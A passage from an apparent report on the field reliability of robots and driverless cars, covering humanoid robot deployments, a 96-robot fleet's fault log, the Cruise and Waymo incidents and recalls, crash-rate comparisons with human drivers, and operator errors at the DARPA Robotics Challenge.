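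Figure AI describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but does not give a count, so the mean time between failures cannot be calculated. It set targets of more than 99 percent correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but did not publish results for either. Each cycle handled three parts within a limit of 84 seconds, so 90,000 parts should have taken about 700 of the roughly 1,250 hours. The robot may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the production line or working more slowly than required.

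BMW's description of the early months was more modest than Figure AI's. In February 2025 Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a Figure robot had worked only outside production hours, practising picking up and placing parts. A single robot then did the same limited job during production. The later total of 1,250 hours is consistent with this scale, since it equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of work for one robot.

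Hands are another weak point. In *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026), the Chinese business outlet Yicai interviewed a manager at a company whose robots move boxes in warehouses and factories. The manager, who spoke under a pseudonym, said some hands from the supplier Inspire Robots had broken after about 50 lifts of 5 kilograms. The manager found this excusable in a hand that cost less than 10,000 yuan, but said a factory needs hands that last 10,000 uses. Inspire Robots replied that the case was not typical and that its load tests ran for up to a million cycles.

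The supplier also said some of its hands were too weak because it had given them hard plastic shells, which were designed when its customers were research laboratories that rarely subjected the hands to strong forces. Once customers fitted the hands to working robots, it started making some models entirely of metal. Carlson and Murphy had found the same problem in rescue and military robots, whose makers had designed them for a narrow range of conditions.

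Even a good robot hand may wear out quickly in a warehouse. Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the logistics company Geek+, told Yicai that leading suppliers' hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand would last between one and two months. Simple two-finger grippers last long enough, but they can't pick up the full variety of goods. Geek+ chose a three-finger hand, partly because it left more room for cables and sturdier motors.

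Figure AI's best evidence of reliability comes from a public test in May 2026. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three Figure 03 robots turned 249,560 packages barcode-side down over 200 hours. Adcock said that there were no failures, but the company did not count the packages that the robots sometimes dropped or misplaced. The robots' batteries lasted about four hours, so when one robot ran low, it went to charge and another took its place.

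The result is a large improvement on the early field robots. A robot with an MTBF of 20 hours would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of working for 200 hours without a failure. But the job was a single indoor task on a level floor, and the three robots probably took turns at the belt, because their average pace of one package every 2.9 seconds was almost the same as a single robot's in an earlier ten-hour contest against an intern. Each robot would then have worked for about 67 hours and handled about 83,000 packages. Hands with the lifetimes that Dong described would probably have survived this test too.

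Factory work also exposes problems that demonstrations miss. In December 2025, the Chinese company AgiBot put its Genie G2 robots into a tablet factory run by Longcheer, and its managers expected an easy start. Yicai reports that once the robots were working under heavy loads and at a fast pace, the managers found and fixed dozens of problems with software, hardware, communications and the connection to the factory's own equipment.

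Figure AI's *Ramping Figure 03 Production* describes a similar experience with a larger fleet. The company had built more than 350 robots and found failures that had been "invisible at a smaller scale". Each robot goes through more than 80 functional tests and thousands of cycles of squats, presses and jogging before it leaves the factory. This "burn-in" makes parts with manufacturing defects fail early, but it cannot show how sound parts will hold up after months of use. Just over 80 percent of the robots passed the final inspection the first time.

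### One day with 96 robots

The fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* had mostly different problems. Its 96 robots stood at fixed stations and packed phones into boxes. Their learned policy ran on cloud servers, so each robot sent camera images over a network and waited for a reply before its next movements. The run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 with a lunch break and totaled about 660 robot-hours.

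Of the 30 fault incidents, 19 began with a computing or network fault, such as a computer that ran out of memory. Nine began with a hardware fault in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors. In the other two, a robot was not ready, for example because nobody had switched it on. The computing and network faults affected 18 robots and lasted a median of 15 minutes. The hardware faults recurred on just six robots and lasted a median of 8 minutes, although the longest lasted 72.

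The robots had one incident every 22 robot-hours, close to the mean time between failures of 24 hours that Carlson and colleagues found two decades earlier. But incidents took up only 1.3 percent of the robots' time, compared with 46 percent for the earlier robots, and lasted about 17 minutes on average instead of 20 hours. The newer robots worked indoors with operators close by, which made repairs much easier than at a disaster site. The 1.3 percent also excludes the time operators spent resetting the workspace and any failure of the cloud servers or the main network link. Even so, the improvement in repair time is large, and much of it came from the recovery software.

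That software restarted the failed process for one robot while the others carried on. A crashed process looks the same as a slow one from outside, so the software terminated any process that stopped responding and started a replacement. Each process had a unique identity, and the system discarded any reply meant for the old one. Otherwise, a robot could have carried out movements calculated for a scene that had since changed. RoboX had similarly driven on using an old scan.

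A simpler design would restart the whole system after every fault. If N robots each have λ faults per hour and a restart takes t hours, the share of time available for work is

availability = 1 ÷ (1 + N × λ × t)

In a simpler design where any fault stops the whole fleet for a ten-minute restart, 96 robots with the measured fault rate would be available 68.5 percent of the time. With 1,024 robots, availability would fall to 16.9 percent, because some robot would fail every two minutes. When each fault stops only the robot it affects, the expected loss stays at 1.3 percent for a fleet of any size. The researchers calculated these figures from a model and did not try the simpler design on the robots.

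Even with the better design, robots 44 to 47 stopped within two minutes of each other when host memory ran out at 17:17, and none returned to work that day. This is a correlated failure, in which one cause makes many copies of a system fail at once. The researchers grouped incidents that began within two minutes of each other, which reduced the 30 incidents to 19 separate events.

The large share of computing and network faults partly reflects the set-up. These robots relied on remote servers for every movement. They each worked for less than seven hours on a flat floor, so there was little time for wear to show. The sample of 30 incidents, nine of them hardware faults, is also too small to establish that hardware matters less than it did in 2003.

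### Which causes need a body

Some of these causes require moving parts, but others can affect any long-running computer system. In *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, Wienke and Wrede (2017) asked robotics developers how often different kinds of defect made their systems fail. Hardware ranked first, followed by configuration, coordination between components, software deployment and communication between processes. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the 61 people who completed the survey mostly worked at universities and answered from memory.

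They also estimated that 24 percent of bugs affected the use of computing resources, most often memory, processor time or network bandwidth. A common cause was a resource leak, in which a program keeps claiming a resource such as memory without releasing it. The program can run normally for hours or days, then crash when the resource runs out. A short test can therefore miss a leak, just as it can miss mechanical wear.

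| Cause | Example in robots | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | Tyres, encoders and hands | Yes |
| Heat and bending cables | Figure 02's forearm | Mostly, though servers also overheat |
| Battery charge | Figure 03's four-hour limit | Yes |
| Wireless range and bandwidth | Rescue robots in cities | Partly, because the robot moves away from its operator |
| Memory exhaustion | Robots 44 to 47 | No |
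| Lost connections | Network interruptions in the 96-robot run | No |
| Bad configuration | Second to hardware in the developers' ratings | No |
| Dependence on other services | Robots that wait for a policy in the cloud | No |

The older failure counts don't divide neatly between these groups, because a control-system failure, for example, may be a software bug or a broken circuit board. The 96-robot run is easier to divide, and 19 of its 30 incidents (63 percent) came from computing and networks. This was one day with one fleet, but it shows that most faults can have little to do with a robot's arms or wheels.

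Hardware and software faults also differ in how they spread and how people fix them. Parts wear out at different times on different robots, and a technician has to replace each one. A software fault often disappears after a restart, at least for a while, and engineers can send a correction to every machine. Figure AI, for instance, can update its whole fleet at once, which means a bad update could reach every robot just as quickly.

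Wienke and Wrede left the robot's environment out of their list of causes because a difficult environment is not a defect in the system. In eight answers to an open question about other causes, respondents still named the complexity of the environment or changes in it.

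## Perception failures and rare situations: the record of driverless cars

The largest public record of machines operating in an open world comes from driverless cars. The cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, and American regulators require their operators to report crashes and explain safety defects in public filings. The best-documented failures happened because the software misjudged a situation or the company had not prepared for it, not because of worn parts or flat batteries.

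### How perception goes wrong

A driverless car turns sensor readings into movement in four steps, and an error in one step carries over into the next. First, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect the readings. These sensors can miss or distort things, as when glare washes out a camera image or the car's own body hides whatever is close to its wheels. Software then groups the readings into objects, labels each one by type, such as car or pedestrian, and tracks it over time. It may mislabel an object or lose track of one that is still there. Next, the software predicts where each object will go. Finally, a planner uses these predictions to choose the car's path and speed.

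If the earlier steps go wrong, the planner can treat false information as certain. In an invented example, a planner assigns a penalty of 1,000,000 to driving over a person and 10 to blocking a lane. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone is under the car, moving has an expected penalty of 10,000, so the car stays where it is. If the tracking software has lost the person and puts the chance at zero, the expected penalty for moving is also zero, and the car drives off no matter how large the penalty for driving over someone is.

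Some failures happen in conditions that engineers have prepared for, such as a flooded road. Engineers can write a rule for these conditions, test it and correct it. Other failures happen in situations that nobody anticipated, where the car has to fall back on a general response such as braking for any obstacle or calling for help. The line between the two isn't sharp, because a condition that engineers prepared for can take an unexpected form.

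### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise commissioned reports from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

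The taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal, and walked across the taxi's lane. The taxi was tracking her but kept accelerating, because its learned prediction model calculated that she would be out of the way in time. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane. Koopman points out that under California's road rules, drivers should slow down in this situation.

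About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph. The taxi's camera recorded the impact, but within a second the tracking software lost her, and it identified her only intermittently after that.

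She entered the taxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Immediate braking would have avoided any contact, but the taxi sped up slightly. Half a second later the software sent a command to brake because it had detected something in the road, which it did not need to identify first. This general response was right but came too late, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

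The taxi then made a worse error. Its front had hit the woman and its left front wheel had run over her, but its lidar had a poor view of anything so close to the bumper, and the software classified the collision as an impact on the taxi's side. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, which was meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that, according to Exponent, this happened because the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

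The taxi reached 7.7 mph while a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin. The software registered the spin as a problem with the car's motion and stopped the taxi 8.8 seconds after the impact, still without detecting her. If it had not stopped then, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote assistants had connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving by then.

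Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The design was at fault because it let a car move after a collision before anyone had established where the victim was. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Engineers could have written a rule that a person who disappears next to the car is probably still there, even though nobody could have listed that exact sequence in advance. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, since the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged in a statement that this was partly because the state said the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision.

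Cruise's taxis had been publicly criticised for repeatedly stopping and blocking traffic. Koopman also suggests that this criticism may have encouraged engineers to favour clearing the road, which could explain the hurry to pull over.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars had a similar conflict between staying put and getting out of the way. American drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but then drove past it too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

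Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, so it drove on. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the release, which changed the prediction step and caused a failure in the planning step.

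Waymo identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The cars involved in those five may not all have been updated yet.

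A January 2026 failure had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

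On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (Chen 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after the update was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the update did not end the problem. But this doesn't show that the update had no effect, because the faulty software was on the road for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the inquiry, and Waymo's mileage grew quickly in that year.

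### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before going. Waymo had introduced this precaution early on, when its fleet was much smaller.

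In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, requests began to come in faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops caused by ordinary congestion, and over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself.

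San Francisco's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the time on hold. The city thinks its count is too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

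The power cut caused a correlated failure, since many cars needed help at once. As an invented example, suppose 800 cars each need one minute of help every four hours. If they ask at unrelated times, they generate 200 minutes of work an hour, which four assistants can just about handle. If a power cut makes every car ask every ten minutes, the work rises to 4,800 minutes an hour and requires 80 assistants. The company could not have predicted such a surge from its average on ordinary days. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants who treat each car separately may struggle to clear a jam.

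Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The distinction is useful, though the rule that made the cars wait was part of their design. Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge. The city replied that power cuts and earthquakes will certainly happen, and that its dispatchers had already struggled to get an effective response from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025. Waymo's engineers had listed the condition that each car met, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars meeting it at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests from its cars and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often.

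### Floods and closed lanes in 2026

Most of the newer filings concern well-known road hazards. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The car's perception had worked, at least in part, but its response was wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. This narrowed the operational design domain and left the car's handling of floods for a later update.

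Roadworks have been harder to deal with. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced extra precautions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and resumed it after updating the software in June.

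In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state acted because three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One covers closed freeway lanes and the other covers junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy for it.

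Engineers list "construction zone" as a single situation, but crews lay out cones, signs and lorries differently each time. This may be why a fix that worked for the zones seen in May did not cover those seen in the autumn.

### Crash rates against human drivers

These failures have to be weighed against a very good crash record. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance at the average local crash rate.

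| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they account for chance variation in the counts but not for errors in the comparison. The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

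Waymo estimated the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusted for NHTSA's estimate that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the reduction as 68 percent, and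 the number of crashes implies an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent. The reduction for injury crashes was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. The study found 88 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than with human-driven cars. Compared only with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

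The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco and a 4 percent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's weighting may also raise the human crash rate there, since its cars drive mostly in busy districts. The estimated benefit in a difficult city therefore depends a good deal on the method.

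The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two other limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, and freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the objection about empty cars, but the lack of freeway driving matters more, because the 2026 filings on closed lanes concern freeways, which Waymo's published crash comparison also leaves out.

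The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the figures don't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober and attentive person. They also don't give a separate result for deaths, because Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to produce one. The figures apply only to Waymo. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the companies that report crashes, but without mileage it can compare only the types of crash, not how often they happen.

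Even with these limits, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. The school-bus and closed-lane failures are mistakes that few human drivers would make, but they don't contradict this evidence. They caused no reported collisions, so they don't appear in the crash rates. Similarly, most of Sentry's failure events did not end its missions.

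### What the reliability depends on

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Each expansion exposed a system that already worked elsewhere to new streets and weather. Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026.

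The cars also have a much easier job than a driver who may go anywhere. They use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the software already has the positions of lanes and junctions and can focus on what moves or has changed. Floods and roadworks are difficult partly because they make the map wrong. Waymo can close roads to its fleet within hours, as it did after the flood, and the cities where it operates get little snow. The software can also request help from a person when it is uncertain, so the crash rates reflect the combined performance of the software and its human helpers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, wants regulators to set rules for how companies use this help.

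The crash figures can't show how much each of these measures contributes, but software can be complete enough to drive a car and still be unreliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision, in simulation and on a track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also uncovered several unsafe situations that were new to the researchers.

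### The long tail

Rare situations, which engineers call the long tail, matter because there are so many of them. If 1,000 different situations each occur once in a million miles, a driver would meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet about 12 a year, but would wait about 83 years on average for any particular one.

Many rare situations are combinations of common elements, such as a pedestrian in a crosswalk, a blocked lane or a driver who does not brake. A set of 100 such elements contains 161,700 different groups of three. The Cruise collision combined elements that each occur every day.

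The long tail also explains why progress slows down. Suppose a car fails in ten common situations, each occurring once in 10,000 miles, and in the 1,000 rare ones. Each group causes one failure per 1,000 miles, so the car fails every 500 miles. Once engineers have fixed the ten common situations, it fails every 1,000 miles. Fixing ten rare ones raises the distance between failures only to about 1,010 miles. To double it from 1,000 miles, the engineers would have to fix 500. They also have to wait longer to start each fix, because a single car drives a million miles on average before it meets a given rare situation.

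A large fleet helps a great deal. By the same exponential formula that applies to failures, about 370 of the 1,000 rare situations would still be unseen after a million miles, but only about seven after five million. Waymo drives almost four million miles a week. But there may be many more rare situations, each of them much rarer. If there were a million that each occurred once in a billion miles, one would still occur every 1,000 miles, and after 271 million miles Waymo's cars would not have encountered about 76 percent of them.

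A general response, such as slowing down when the scene is unclear, works in thousands of situations that nobody has listed, so engineers do not have to fix each one separately. Many odd events are also harmless. If a rare situation came up every 1,000 miles, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would mean that at most one in 1,500 led to an injury. But a general response can be wrong in a particular case. Waiting and pulling over are usually safe, but it is dangerous for hundreds of cars to wait in the path of emergency vehicles, or for a car to pull over with a person under it. Updates can also bring back failures in common situations, as happened with the school buses.

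### What disengagement counts can show

Before a company removes the human driver, it tests its cars with a safety driver on board. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving during a test and the safety driver takes over. California has required companies to report disengagements, and people often rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Disengagement reports are useful for finding weaknesses, because they describe what led to each takeover. They can also show one company's progress if it keeps testing on similar roads and giving its drivers the same instructions. They are a poor way to compare companies. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets and tells its drivers to wait until the last moment will report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city centre with cautious drivers, even if its cars drive no better. The number of disengagements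 also doesn't show whether the car would have crashed if the driver had done nothing.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that regulators' event records show what is happening on the road, but that claims about relative safety need crash rates per mile and a comparable human benchmark. Disengagement counts also end once cars run without a safety driver. California now counts long stops in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo told the state that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help.

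Neither count includes mistakes that go unnoticed. If a car drives past a school bus because its software wrongly calculated that it should, the car makes no long stop and may never request help.

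## Operators, bystanders and human rescue

In most records of field robots, people both cause failures and rescue robots that can't continue alone. They cause failures when they give a wrong command or push a robot out of position, as visitors did with RoboX. A remote assistant can get a stalled driverless car moving again, but in Austin an assistant's wrong answer sent one past a school bus. Both roles affect how dependable a robot appears, and most logs count only some of the help.

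### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The fullest account of operators comes from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that held its finals in California in June 2015. Each robot had one hour to drive a car, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut into a wall with a drill, do a surprise task, cross rough ground or debris, and climb stairs. Teams had one run on each of two days. Their operators worked remotely, and the only always-on data link was far too slow for video. According to The Robot Report, three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks.

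The most popular videos of the finals showed robots falling over. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong and compared the answers with the videos. They had competed in a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University (WPI-CMU). Their paper *No Falls, No Resets* describes that team's robot in more detail.

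Every robot in the finals was partly autonomous and partly teleoperated. For the valve task, a WPI-CMU operator sent the robot to the right area and drew a line across the valve in a camera image, and the software then located the valve precisely. The robot planned its own steps and kept its balance, but operators could correct the steps. Some teams gave people more of the work. MIT Technology Review reports that NimbRo, a team from the University of Bonn, had nine people controlling its robot during different tasks.

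All of the top six teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge made major operator errors. Each error led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset, which meant people had to go onto the course and rescue the robot. A team lost ten minutes for a reset, according to Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the main problem and left thinking it was the operators, who were responsible for many of the robots' failures as well as much of their good performance.

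### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Researchers often classify human errors using a scheme by the psychologist James Reason, which *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies to robots. Besides the slips (a right plan carried out wrongly) and mistakes (a wrong plan) that Carlson counted, the scheme includes lapses, in which a person starts with the right plan but loses part of it along the way.

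In Retro Report's *Teaching Robots to Do Easy Stuff Is Still Hard*, a member of MIT's team explains that on the first day they forgot to turn off the process for driving the car, one of about a hundred running on the robot. The robot fell, and the impact stripped the gears in its right arm. It had to skip the drill task that day, and it did worse on the second day because the damage was hard to repair.

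CHIMP, a tracked robot from Carnegie Mellon, caught a limb on the side of the car as it was getting out. IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall* suggests that the operators did not notice. The robot kept trying to get out until it toppled back into the vehicle. If the operators didn't know about the limb, they made a mistake in Reason's sense, because they were following a plan that could not work.

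These errors need different remedies. A software lock could have prevented MIT's fall by keeping the robot in its seat until someone turned off the driving process. CHIMP's operators instead needed a better view of the limb or a sensor that detected the contact.

Time pressure made operators more likely to make errors. CHIMP's operators were trying to finish as fast as possible, while the WPI-CMU team went slowly and finished its first run with about 30 seconds to spare. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, although some people claimed afterwards that CHIMP would not have fallen if it had gone as slowly as the WPI-CMU robot.

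Atkeson and colleagues call operator error the biggest enemy of the robots' performance, but they don't count failures by cause, and the teams' reports were voluntary. It is also debatable which failures count as operator error. MIT's team member called the forgotten driving process a user error, but an engineer could equally blame the software for letting the robot climb out of the car with that process still running. The question of blame also arose with RoboX, whose builders blamed the people who pushed the robots.

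In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) measured task attempts, times and critical incidents instead of relying on the teams' explanations. They compared these measurements with how each team controlled its robot. Teams did better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when they combined data from several sensors in views with different frames of reference. This supports the emphasis on operators, although strong teams may have had both better interfaces and better robots.

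### Broken arms and small differences

Several teams used Atlas, a two-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics. The WPI-CMU team's Atlas had a mean time between failures of hours or, at most, days. Only the manufacturer could repair it, so the team often ran it with broken parts. The electric forearms were the worst problem, and the two rarely worked at the same time.

The team had nevertheless chosen a two-handed method for the drill task, because it was more reliable than a one-handed one when both arms worked. In an invented example, each forearm works 60 percent of the time, independently of the other. A two-handed method that succeeds 95 percent of the time when both arms work would succeed in only 34 percent of all attempts. A one-handed method that either arm can do, and that succeeds 80 percent of the time with a working arm, would succeed in 67 percent. WPI-CMU failed the drill task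 on both days, once because of a program design error and once because a forearm broke. IHMC, a Florida research institute with the same model of robot, used one hand and succeeded both times.

IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU also had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance, even though all three had tested their robots extensively in simulation and on replicas of the course. IHMC had tried especially hard to follow good software practices, but an undetected bug still helped cause a fall on the stairs.

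Small differences between the replicas and the real course caused further trouble. KAIST, the South Korean team that won, had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A Japanese team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. WPI-CMU had to change settings that had been stable for a long time, perhaps because the robot was running on its battery for the first time. In an earlier DARPA project on walking robots, Atkeson and colleagues had seen behaviours that worked perfectly in their laboratories become erratic on a supposedly identical set-up at DARPA's test site.

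The engineers doubt that more simulation would have made a substantial difference. A simulation includes only the effects that its programmers put into it, and the engineers list many that had surprised them, such as joint friction that changes with leaking oil, dust and temperature, and varying delays between two computers. They also doubt that mathematical proofs about the software would have helped much, because such proofs depend on similar simplifications. They think more time with the actual robot on the replica course would have helped. These judgements come from experience, but nobody tested them by preparing two similar teams in different ways.

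### Giving operators time to step in

The WPI-CMU robot was the only one that tried every task on both days without a fall or a reset. Its team credits software that stopped the robot when it was about to push itself over. The software tracked the capture point, which is roughly the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest, and corrected it for outside forces:

corrected capture point = c + v × √(z ÷ g) + F × z ÷ (m × g)

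Here c is the point on the ground below the robot's centre of mass, v is the speed of the centre of mass, z is its height, g is the acceleration due to gravity, F is the sideways force on the robot and m is its mass. If the corrected point leaves the area covered by the feet, the robot is likely to fall. The last term matters most when the robot works with its hands. If a 150-kilogram robot stands still with its centre of mass 1 metre up, and a wall pushes back on it with a force of 100 newtons, the corrected point moves by about 7 centimetres, although the robot's posture and speed have not changed.

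On the second day, the robot's right forearm failed as it started to cut, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. When the point used to track its balance left a safe region between the feet, the software froze the arms and kept the robot balancing until an operator moved it back to a stable position. The software prevented two falls during the finals. On the first day, people caught an error themselves when they saw that the robot had put a foot across two cinder blocks. They stopped it, worked out a recovery and got it moving again.

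IHMC used a simpler warning, a beep that sounded when the capture point was off by about 2 centimetres. At 4 centimetres, arm movements stopped automatically. This let the operators be less cautious, and they no longer had to check every movement several times for possible collisions. IHMC also found that its robot walked faster and fell less often when a fall would not end the run, for example because the rules allowed a reset. IHMC attributed this to a change in the operators' attitudes.

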